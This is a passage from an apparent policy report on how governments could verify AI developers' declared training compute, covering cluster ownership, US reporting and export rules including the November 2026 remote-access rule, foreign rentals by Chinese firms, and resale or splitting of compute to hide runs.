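| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | December 2025: uses the chips of its parent, Google | Only Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 2025: rented, mainly from Amazon and Google. 2026: also rents from SpaceX and CoreWeave, and has started to lease sites for itself | Its providers, but perhaps no single company for the leased sites |
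| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | December 2025: Meta owned about 90% and rented the rest | Providers, for the rented part only |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | December 2025: about 90% in SpaceX's own Colossus data centres | Providers, for the rented part only |
| Microsoft's own laboratory | No estimate | Early 2026: Microsoft's cloud, which includes some capacity from smaller providers | Microsoft, and the smaller providers for their part |
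| Main Chinese laboratories | No estimate for any one laboratory | Early 2026: not known by laboratory | Not known |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. About 3 million of these belonged to the developer's own corporate group, so roughly half of the compute had no outside provider. That share is uncertain. Using the low ends of the intervals for Google and Meta and the high ends for OpenAI and Anthropic gives about a third, and using the opposite ends gives about two-thirds.

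The intervals are wide because Google and Meta don't publish how much of their compute goes to their AI laboratories. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its AI compute served cloud customers in 2025, but that half includes companies using Google's own Gemini models. Epoch AI had to guess the rest, and put DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at between 32% and 67%. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users, and Epoch AI calls its assumption about Meta's split "vibe-sy".

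The figures also cover much more than training. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Anthropic spent at least two-thirds of its compute budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The share of training done on owned machines could therefore be higher or lower than half.

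Chip ownership on its own would be an even worse guide. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, but they rent out a large part of it. Epoch AI counts all Chinese companies as one group, so its data don't distinguish a laboratory with its own chips from one that rents from a Chinese cloud company. Epoch AI thinks most of these chips are in China, and it estimates smuggled chips separately.

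### Between renting and owning

Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, is close to an ordinary rental. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. Amazon owns the chips, so it could file a cloud report. Matching that report to Anthropic's declaration would be easier than usual, because all of the campus's chips and electricity use would belong to one customer. Anthropic (2025) describes the data centres that the company Fluidstack is building in Texas and New York as "custom built for Anthropic". Fluidstack could report as much as Amazon only if it also supplied or ran the servers.

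Under Anthropic's newer plan, Anthropic Direct, several companies would each hold part of what a single cloud provider would know. According to Forlini, partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper article based on Financial Times reporting, says that Anthropic controls the program's chips and that the buildings are made to its specifications. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has five-year leases with Broadcom for Google-designed chips, at a total rent of about $161 billion.

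In such an arrangement, the company that leases out the chips knows their type and number but may never visit the site. The landlord knows the building and its power supply. If Anthropic runs the software, only Anthropic knows which jobs the chips ran and when. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes other American sites that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own and Anthropic will rent. Such an investor could confirm that a lease exists but would probably know little about the computing.

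The size of Anthropic's data-centre leasing deals suggests that they will supply a large part of its compute. Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* puts the deals signed so far at $530 billion. Anthropic told investors that it wants to depend less on cloud companies that also compete with it. OpenAI has announced that it will start using chips of its own design later in 2026, and it intends to buy Google's chips, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. A cloud provider may still be able to report on the use of chips that a developer designed or bought. If Oracle installed OpenAI's chips and ran the servers, for example, it would have a record of the hours used.

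According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's own AI laboratory was probably the only user of the company's Colossus data centres near Memphis until May 2026, so no outside company could have reported on its training. SpaceX then rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October. SpaceX could now file a cloud report on each of these customers, but it could still only file a self-declaration for its own laboratory.

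When Google, Microsoft and Amazon train models on their own clouds, any report would come from the developer itself. They have the staff and systems to measure customers' use and could measure their own laboratories in the same way. Meta has no cloud business but rents from several companies that do. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta rented only about 91,000 of its AI laboratory's 996,000 H100-equivalents, so an official who had only the cloud reports would greatly underestimate its computing capacity.

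### The duty to report large clusters

The US government tried to get information about these clusters from their owners. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 AI order, told the Commerce Department to require any company that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At 35% of its peak, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

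On 26 January 2024 the Department sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning very large models. That September it proposed to make the reporting permanent, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The text in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, would have applied to US persons that did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

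- train a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second.

Such a company would email the Bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

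The Bureau would have to ask about training plans, the security of the training process, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. The order had told owners to report a cluster's location and computing power, but these were not among the required topics, though the Bureau could ask about other matters too. The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to be above the thresholds and estimated that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the answers.

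The proposal did not specify a number format for the cluster threshold, which could have mattered in practice. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its theoretical maximum was 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, just below the threshold, and about 2 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers, twice the threshold. The proposal's phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the 8-bit figure, but a company that preferred not to report could have argued for the 16-bit one.

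The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped taking comments on the proposed survey on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the AI order three months later, and a public tracker of federal rules still listed the survey as a proposal in February 2026. The Department based the survey on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence, and on powers delegated to it by a 2012 order. A future administration could therefore send a similar survey without the AI order, if the Act still allowed it.

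### Why cluster reports are self-declarations

Under the September 2024 proposal, the Department could have received two reports about a run on rented chips, one from the provider on acquiring the cluster and one from the developer on the run. Because the provider would not have had to name the customer, comparing the reports would have been a weak check, but it could have exposed a declared run too large for the cluster. When Google or Meta trained on its own cluster, the same company would have written both reports, and could easily have made them agree if it wanted to understate a run.

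A developer's report on its cluster is still easier to check than its report on a training run. A run leaves logs and a file of parameters, which the developer keeps. A cluster occupies a very large building and needs equipment from suppliers. An inspector who knew the address could count the rows of servers, and officials could look for buildings that no company had reported.

The largest run at a site may also use far fewer chips than the cluster contains. Meta's biggest disclosed run of 2025, for its Llama 4 Behemoth model, used 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, although the company had the cluster of 100,000. Officials could have used an accurate report on the cluster as a warning that a run three times as large was possible, but not as a check on the declared figure.

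### What chip makers, landlords and power companies know

Without a cloud provider, an authority would have to piece together a second record from companies that supply the developer.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the firms that assemble servers | Type and number of chips, date of delivery | Where the chips are, when they started work and which team uses them |
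| Lease of a building or of space in one | Landlord or colocation company, which rents out space, power and cooling for customers' own machines | Site, dates and contracted power | Usually the chips, and what they compute |
| Electricity supply | Utility or grid operator | Peak power, and use over time | The chip model, which of several users drew the power, and electricity that the site generates itself |

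Epoch AI points out that chip makers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chips. An authority would therefore need the assemblers' records as well. Installation can take weeks or months after delivery. Google's main outside seller is Broadcom, which supplies the Google-designed chips that make up about three-quarters of Google's computing power.

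Chip sales, like a provider's bill, would give an upper limit on a developer's training compute, but a much looser one, because an owner can keep using its chips. Suppose the fictional Aubrac AI bought 100,000 chips instead of renting them for 90 days. The rental capped its training at 7.8 × 10^26 operations, whereas ownership would cap it at about 3.2 × 10^27 after one year and twice that after two.

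For the biggest companies, the limit would rule out almost nothing. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. At 35% of peak speed, those chips could complete nearly 190 training runs of 10^26 operations each in a year. Sales records therefore could not rule out an undeclared run by Meta, whereas officials can use cloud records to rule one out for most customers.

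Landlords are useful mainly because they can connect a developer's name to an address. As with cloud reports, the authority would need a list of the developer's affiliates. If the developer owns the land, or shares ownership with investors as Meta will at its planned Hyperion data centre, the lender or joint owner may be the only outsider with documents like a landlord's.

A large site needs a grid connection, which can take years to arrange, so a power company may know about a new cluster long before a model exists. The size of a power contract could also be used to screen out small sites. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts to serve users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. Based on Epoch AI's figures for 2025 chips, a 30-megawatt site could hold at most about 36,000 H100-equivalents, too few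 to reach 10^20 operations a second.

Converting power into compute is less precise for large sites. River Bend, a data centre that Hut 8 is developing in Louisiana for Anthropic Direct, will provide about 245 megawatts, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. If that figure covers only the servers, Epoch AI's figures imply about 170,000 H100-equivalents with H100s, or almost 300,000 with Nvidia's newer GB200s. The chip maker's records would remove most of that uncertainty.

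### How well outsiders can already estimate clusters

Epoch AI's work is a fair test of this approach, since it estimates compute from sales, electrical power, spending and satellite images without the legal right to demand records. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, it estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents from power and 1.64 million from reported spending on cloud services. For the end of 2024, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, about 30% apart. An authority with access to contracts should be able to produce better estimates.

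Epoch AI's narrowest estimate is for SpaceX, because SpaceX has published chip counts and power figures for Colossus, including in its share prospectus. SpaceX had good reason to be accurate, since investors can sue over false statements, but the estimate still rests on the company's own figures. Those figures also did not settle when the second group of chips in Colossus 2 started running. Epoch AI's model based on satellite images suggested that the group was not yet running in January 2026, though the institute allowed a one-in-three chance that some of it was running by the end of 2025. For a three-month training run, uncertainty about the start date could matter as much as the chip count.

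Companies that sell compute also disclose some contracts to investors. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus names its contract with Anthropic, while Google's and Amazon's larger deals are only included in the totals in their accounts. Officials would need to see the contracts themselves.

None of these records shows what the chips were computing. The most promising addition is the faster electricity meter that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated, which a utility could install at the grid connection without entering the site. At Colossus 2, the meter would need to be on a circuit serving only one company, because SpaceX's own laboratory and its tenants could be training in the same building.

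### Treating the developer as its own provider

Egan and Heim suggested broadening the definition of "compute provider", which could then include companies using their own machines. A large technology company with enough compute to pass the threshold would monitor its own use and keep records, much as it would for a customer. They thought this might make the scheme last longer and called for more research on it.

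A cloud provider's report is a useful check because a different company writes it. If Meta's data-centre staff reported on Meta's AI laboratory, both would answer to the same executives, and no other company would hold an invoice that could contradict them. An unaudited in-house report would probably be worth little more than a cloud report copied from the customer's own estimate.

There are reasons to require the records anyway. If the rules covered only cloud providers, the government would know much more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Google and Meta, which can afford their own data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* draws a similar contrast between younger companies that must rely on others for compute and giants with the money and credit to build. Applying the same rules to developers' own clusters would also remove a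 small incentive to move training in-house. And a company that has to log its large jobs as they run finds it harder to invent an explanation a year later.

The records would be much more useful if an auditor compared them with the electricity meter, which can partly substitute for a rental bill. Suppose Aubrac's 100,000 chips are in its own building, which draws at most 150 megawatts and so could use up to 324 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. If the utility measured 290 and the jobs in Aubrac's logs would account for only 180, the auditor would ask what used the other 110. Cooling and idle chips also draw power, so before suspecting a hidden run, the auditor would need to estimate their share from test measurements on Aubrac's own machines.

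## Data centres outside the United States

A government can demand reports only from companies under its jurisdiction, and many of the chips that AI developers rent are in other countries. The 2024 proposed rule would have applied abroad through American cloud companies. The November 2026 remote-access rule applies to the chips themselves, so it covers data centres abroad regardless of who owns them, but only if they serve customers from China and certain other countries.

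### American providers and everyone else

The 2024 proposed rule covered the foreign branches of American cloud companies but not their foreign subsidiaries. A branch is legally part of the company, while a subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns. A branch running a data centre in Malaysia would have had to check its foreign customers and report their large training runs. A Malaysian subsidiary running the same data centre would have had neither duty, unless it was reselling its parent's service.

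A foreign-owned cloud company would have had duties only when it resold an American company's services. If it bought its own Nvidia servers and rented them to a developer, it would not have had to report anything. A developer could therefore have avoided the report by renting the same type of chip, perhaps in the same city, from a non-American company.

### Chinese companies renting in South-East Asia

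Chinese developers had a stronger reason to rent abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to chips sent to any country for an entity headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The export rules list the 22 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Country Group D:5. A Chinese company could no longer buy an H100 for its office in Singapore without a licence, but the 2023 rule did not mention renting one.

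Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of America's most advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and companies built data centres in the region to sell computing power to China. Import figures do not show who used the chips, and smugglers probably took some on to China, but newspapers have described individual rentals.

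The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives. The engineers planned to use the 80 terabytes of training data on the drives to build a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. In November 2025 the newspaper described a plan for INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre belonging to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. At 35% of peak speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10^25 operations in about nine weeks. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model above the European threshold on such a cluster, and the Indonesian provider would be the only outside company with a record of the run.

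*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports another case, in which US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. If the officials are right, the chips themselves may have changed hands. Smuggled chips are much harder to oversee than rented ones, because the last accurate record shows only their delivery to the company that passed them on.

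### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the Remote Access Security Act

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Its exceptions would have covered much of the trade. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners whose companies could receive chips without a licence. Small orders elsewhere were also exempt, up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per recipient per year.

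TPP, the export rules' measure of a chip's speed, is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, so the measure avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 survey's cluster threshold. The exemption for small orders came to about 1,700 H100s.

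Companies that wanted to build larger data centres could apply for advance approval as "validated end users". A company with worldwide approval had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. It would also have had to report to the Bureau. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, recipients of certain exports had to certify that they would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside a group of permitted countries. For deliveries above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the Bureau had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

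These documents would have given the Bureau a record of large foreign data centres whether or not an American company owned them. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

The Bureau instead issued guidance warning exporters that they might need a licence if they knew that a foreign IaaS provider would use the chips to train models for a Chinese company and that the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance also listed warning signs of diversion and asked exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 6,500 H100s. It did not require routine reports, and it gave exporters little to act on if they knew nothing about a provider's customers. The Department withdrew a draft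 of a replacement rule in March 2026.

Two narrower measures in 2026 dealt with parts of the problem. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China itself, including that the recipient screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. On 31 May the Bureau confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Neither measure settled whether a Chinese company could rent chips from an unrelated provider in Malaysia.

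A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department restrict access to chips through cloud services as it already restricts exports. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a very large majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law when the Bureau acted in November, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends.

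### The new licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the Bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The Bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

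Its central provision, the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs a licence to export or transfer these items if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain customers. Those customers are companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

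The limit applies to the total at one data centre or across "linked data centres". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as sites connected physically or digitally to work as a single pooled resource. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to check whether they must combine the sites' totals, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. A cloud company that balances its work across Tokyo, Frankfurt and São Paulo might have to count its Chinese customers in all three cities together.

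WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the rule's limit also applies to all the restricted companies combined. If so, ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed it, although none could train a large model on 100 chips.

There are no general licence exceptions, and the Bureau decides each application individually. The only exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, posts or videos. To qualify, the data centre must provide the computing power only for such systems, the systems may not generate new content, and the company relying on the exclusion must file a report with the Bureau. The exclusion may be hard to enforce because a video platform trains its recommender models on the same chips that could train a language model. A provider that doesn't measure its customers' work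 would have to rely on their own descriptions of it.

Data centres that already provided more than the limit before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may face future export restrictions. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. That could determine whether a foreign operator that already has all the chips it needs is legally required to apply or only has a commercial reason to.

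### How many chips the limit allows

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre exceeds the limit with 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* makes the same conversion for other hardware and puts the limit at 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five of its 72-chip racks.

At 35% of peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^17 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. They would need about twelve years to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and more than 14 months to reach the European one of 10^25. With 8-bit numbers, they would reach the American threshold in about six years.

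To finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 37,000 H100s, 49 times the limit. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 3,700, nearly five times the limit. The restriction therefore applies to clusters far smaller than those that matter for the reporting thresholds, and a Chinese developer cannot get near a large run on foreign chips by staying just under the limit at one provider. INF Tech's planned cluster would be nearly seven times the limit. The 300 servers in Malaysia would be about three times the limit if each held eight H100s.

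The limit is also less than half the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, which counted the chips that a recipient bought in a year. The new limit counts the chips that restricted customers can use, regardless of who bought them, when they were bought or how long the customers use them. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s for five years without exceeding the limit, although renting 1,000 for a weekend would exceed it.

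### Knowing the customer's customers

The Bureau has put much of the work on the companies that sell chips and servers, which now have to find out who rents from the data centres they supply. Suppose Kaikyo Cloud, a fictional Japanese company, wants to buy 20,000 H100s from an American server maker. Japan is not one of the countries to which every shipment needs a licence, so the outcome depends on Kaikyo's customers.

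Before shipping, the server maker must obtain information about Kaikyo's checks on its customers, including whether anyone based in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. The server maker must be able to give this information to the Bureau. If Kaikyo plans to rent 5,000 of the chips to a company from Shanghai, that customer alone would have access to about 79 million TPP, and the server maker would need a licence.

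If Kaikyo instead refuses to answer, or has never asked its customers who owns them, the server maker must treat this as a warning sign. Unless the server maker can resolve the doubt, the Bureau will presume that it knew of a prohibited use. Under the 2024 proposed rule, officials would have had to prove deliberate ignorance. Under the new rule, a data centre that doesn't ask may be unable to buy chips. The seller still earns money from the sale and so has a reason to accept a weak answer, but it would have to keep that answer on file.

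If Kaikyo has no restricted customers, the server maker can ship without a licence but must tell Kaikyo that serving such customers above the limit would require the Bureau's authorisation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that whoever uses or transfers the chips for the restricted purpose must obtain that licence. If the Shanghai company asked for 1,000 of the chips two years later, Kaikyo would need a licence to agree, even though no chip would have moved, because the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within the country.

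The rule contains no exception for foreign data centres run by companies with US headquarters, according to WilmerHale, so a Japanese subsidiary of an American cloud company would also need a licence.

The Bureau's reading of "for" goes further. According to Holland & Knight, the rule's preamble extends the requirement to a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. Kaikyo would then need to know what a Korean software company was training on Kaikyo's machines and for whom. Unless the contract named the Chinese company, Kaikyo could learn whom the models were for only from the customer, so this part of the check depends heavily on the customer answering honestly.

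### Five more countries and monthly reports

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever will use them. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Holland & Knight also mentions a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions among companies the Bureau has approved.

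A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need a licence in the five countries, provided that its supplier reports to the Bureau every month. The supplier must file by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
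- the destination and any additional end users;
- the export classification, product name and TPP;
- the quantity and the date of the transaction.

If an American cloud company received 20,000 H100s in Malaysia, the report would show their number, type and month of arrival. An official could calculate that the cluster would perform at most 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days with 16-bit numbers, or about 5.4 × 10^25 at 35% of peak speed. Such a sales record could help check declarations about developers' own clusters, and the Bureau would receive it without having to ask. But the report does not cover who rents the chips afterwards, and no such report exists for shipments to most other countries.

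### The dispute over earlier rentals

In the preamble, the Bureau argues that the 2023 licence requirement for chips exported "for an entity" in China already covered some rentals. On this view, an exporter has needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the total computing power. The Bureau advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

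The older and new requirements apply to different data centres. A provider that rented 9,000 of its 20,000 H100s to a Chinese company would have passed the older test but would exceed the new limit many times over. A provider that rented all of its 500 H100s to the same company would be under the new limit, but its supplier would apparently have needed a licence under the older requirement.

The Bureau's reading is possible, since a chip installed mainly so that a Chinese company can use it is in some sense "for" that company. But WilmerHale quotes earlier advice from the Bureau that the "service of providing computational capacity" was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed a new law to control such services. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's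 claims about past deployments "contestable", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the idea that the prohibition had existed all along without anyone noticing.

A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a good defence against a penalty. It would also have a reason not to report itself, because that could amount to accepting the Bureau's interpretation. Self-disclosures could help the government oversee past training by giving it the first systematic record of the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad between 2023 and 2026, but the companies with the largest rentals have the most to lose by disclosing them.

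The same dispute affects the rule's future. A chip that leaves the United States is an export, and the Bureau has long set conditions on how exports are used, so its power to require a licence for the sale seems fairly secure. Its claim that a Japanese company needs American permission to accept a new customer for chips it already owns is more open to challenge. WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau clearly has the authority to impose every part of the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on export controls. If a court agreed, the Bureau could still refuse to let anyone sell more chips to a data centre that took on restricted customers. Operators that need new chips every few years would probably comply, but one content with its existing chips could ignore the threat.

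### What the Bureau's files could confirm

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Although the rule was not designed to check developers' declarations, it should produce several kinds of record.

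| Record | Who holds it | Possible use in checking a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | The Bureau | Would presumably identify the data centre, the restricted customer and the computing power it wants |
| Supplier's information on a data centre's customers | The supplier, which must be able to provide it | Shows whether the data centre checked who owns its customers |
| Filing for a recommender system | The Bureau | Identifies a rental whose declared purpose excludes language models |
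| Monthly report for the five countries | The Bureau | Number and type of chips delivered to American-owned companies |

The law firms' summaries of the rule describe licences, records, notices and monthly sales reports, but mention no duty to report a training run, its dates or the number of chip-hours. A licence could at most set an upper limit on a customer's computation. If a Shanghai company had a licence to use 5,000 H100s for a year, it could perform no more than 3.1 × 10^26 operations on them, even with 8-bit numbers.

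Suppose the company then notified the European Commission of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. The licence could not disprove the figure, because the company could have used other chips in China. If it declared 0.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the European threshold, the licence would show only that it could have performed far more. For most Chinese developers, the foreign rental will be part of a total that no American agency can see, so a licence file is more useful for learning that a large customer exists than for checking its figures.

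The Bureau could get better evidence by issuing licences on condition that the data centre records each restricted customer's chip-hours and reports when any job on more than, say, 1,000 chips starts and ends. The January 2026 rule on sales to China shows that the Bureau is willing to make licences conditional on recipients checking their customers. Chinese customers might refuse to rent on those terms, but a customer with no other lawful source of that many Nvidia chips would have little bargaining power.

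### Data centres and customers outside the rule

The remote-access rule regulates chips that have left the United States. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule's text does not cover renting them to a Chinese company. The table shows how the two rules would treat a Shanghai company that rented 5,000 H100s, or Chinese chips of similar total speed. The 2024 proposed rule would have required a training-run report only if the run was large enough.

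| Data centre | 2024 proposed rule | November 2026 remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| In Texas | Identity check and training-run report | No licence |
| In Japan, run by a branch of an American company | Identity check and training-run report | Licence |
| In Japan, run by a subsidiary of an American company | Nothing, unless it resold its parent's service | Licence |
| In Japan, with a Japanese owner and Nvidia chips | Nothing, unless it resold an American service | Licence |
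| In Malaysia, with a Malaysian owner and Chinese chips | Nothing, unless it resold an American service | Normally no licence |

The first row shows the oddest result. The new rule does not require a provider in Texas to get a licence before renting the Shanghai company 5,000 chips, and the provider does not have to report the rental either, because the 2024 proposed rule never took effect. American officials could at least investigate a provider in the United States, but they would first have to learn of the rental.

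The rule would also produce no record of how much a developer from an unrestricted country had computed. If the fictional French laboratory Aubrac AI rented 100,000 H100s from Kaikyo for 90 days, the server maker would question Kaikyo, establish that Aubrac had no Chinese owners, and ask nothing further. This gap is much larger for checking declarations than for export control, because companies such as Aubrac are the ones the European Commission expects to file them.

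Chinese-made chips pose the hardest problem. American jurisdiction over foreign chips depends on the US technology used to make them. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export rules, because they were probably made with American technology and without a licence. The warning may deter a bank in London from renting them, but it is unlikely to influence a Chinese cloud company, and it gives the Bureau no customer records. The November rule is meant to limit the supply by making it harder for chip factories outside China to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers.

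### Arguments over the rule

Supporters of the rule think it is inconsistent to bar a company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over the internet. The rule's text describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many members of both parties agree with the aim.

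Critics have focused on how the government issued the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale took the statement about the rule's authorship as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. If BIS did not write the rule, it may find it harder to explain terms such as "significant" computing power, which WilmerHale says the rule does not define for existing data centres. Holland & Knight expects a heavy compliance burden throughout the supply chain, from chip designers to cloud companies.

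The most important disagreement for oversight is whether to refuse Chinese customers or to serve and monitor them. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 for monitoring, partly because they expected a blanket ban to push China towards its own chips. The Bureau has said it aims to make it harder for Chinese and other restricted companies to train advanced models, which suggests that it will refuse many large applications. Each refusal may slow a developer down, especially while Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips to replace the rented ones, but it also removes a customer from the records of a provider that the United States can influence.

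Under case-by-case review, the Bureau could follow either policy, and the first decisions on existing data centres, expected around February 2027, should show which one it prefers. Meanwhile, host countries may collect their own records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia required this for Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, it would have a record of data centres that the American rule does not cover.

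## Resellers, split accounts and false identities

Even when a reporting rule covers a data centre, the provider's report may not name the company that trained the model. The developer may have rented the chips through a reseller, divided the run among several providers, or signed up under another identity. The authority would then have trouble matching the provider's chip count to the developer's declaration.

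| | What a provider's record shows | What it lacks | Main counter-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | All the chip-hours, under the reseller's name | The reseller's customers | Make resellers identify and report their customers |
| Splitting | The developer's name and one share of the chip-hours | The shares at other providers | Lower the reporting threshold and have one authority add up the reports |
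| False identity | All the chip-hours, under a false or unfamiliar name | The people who control the customer | Check who owns the customer and where its money comes from |

### Resale

Compute can pass through several companies before it reaches a developer. Suppose a leasing company owns 37,000 chips and leases them to an American cloud provider. The provider rents them to Kaikyo Cloud, the fictional Japanese company, which this time has no chips of its own. Kaikyo then rents them to Aubrac AI for 90 days, long enough for a run of 10^26 operations.

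| Company | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing company | Type and number of chips | Who uses them |
| American provider | Chips, hours, location, network and power use | Who Kaikyo's customers are |
| Kaikyo Cloud | Aubrac's name, payments and rental period | How hard the chips worked |
| Aubrac AI | What it trained | |

The provider can estimate the size of the run, and Kaikyo can name the customer. An official needs both records and something that links them to the same chips, such as the original contract number. The provider may also notice from network traffic that a single job occupies the whole cluster, which would show the official that Kaikyo has one very large customer rather than several hundred small ones.

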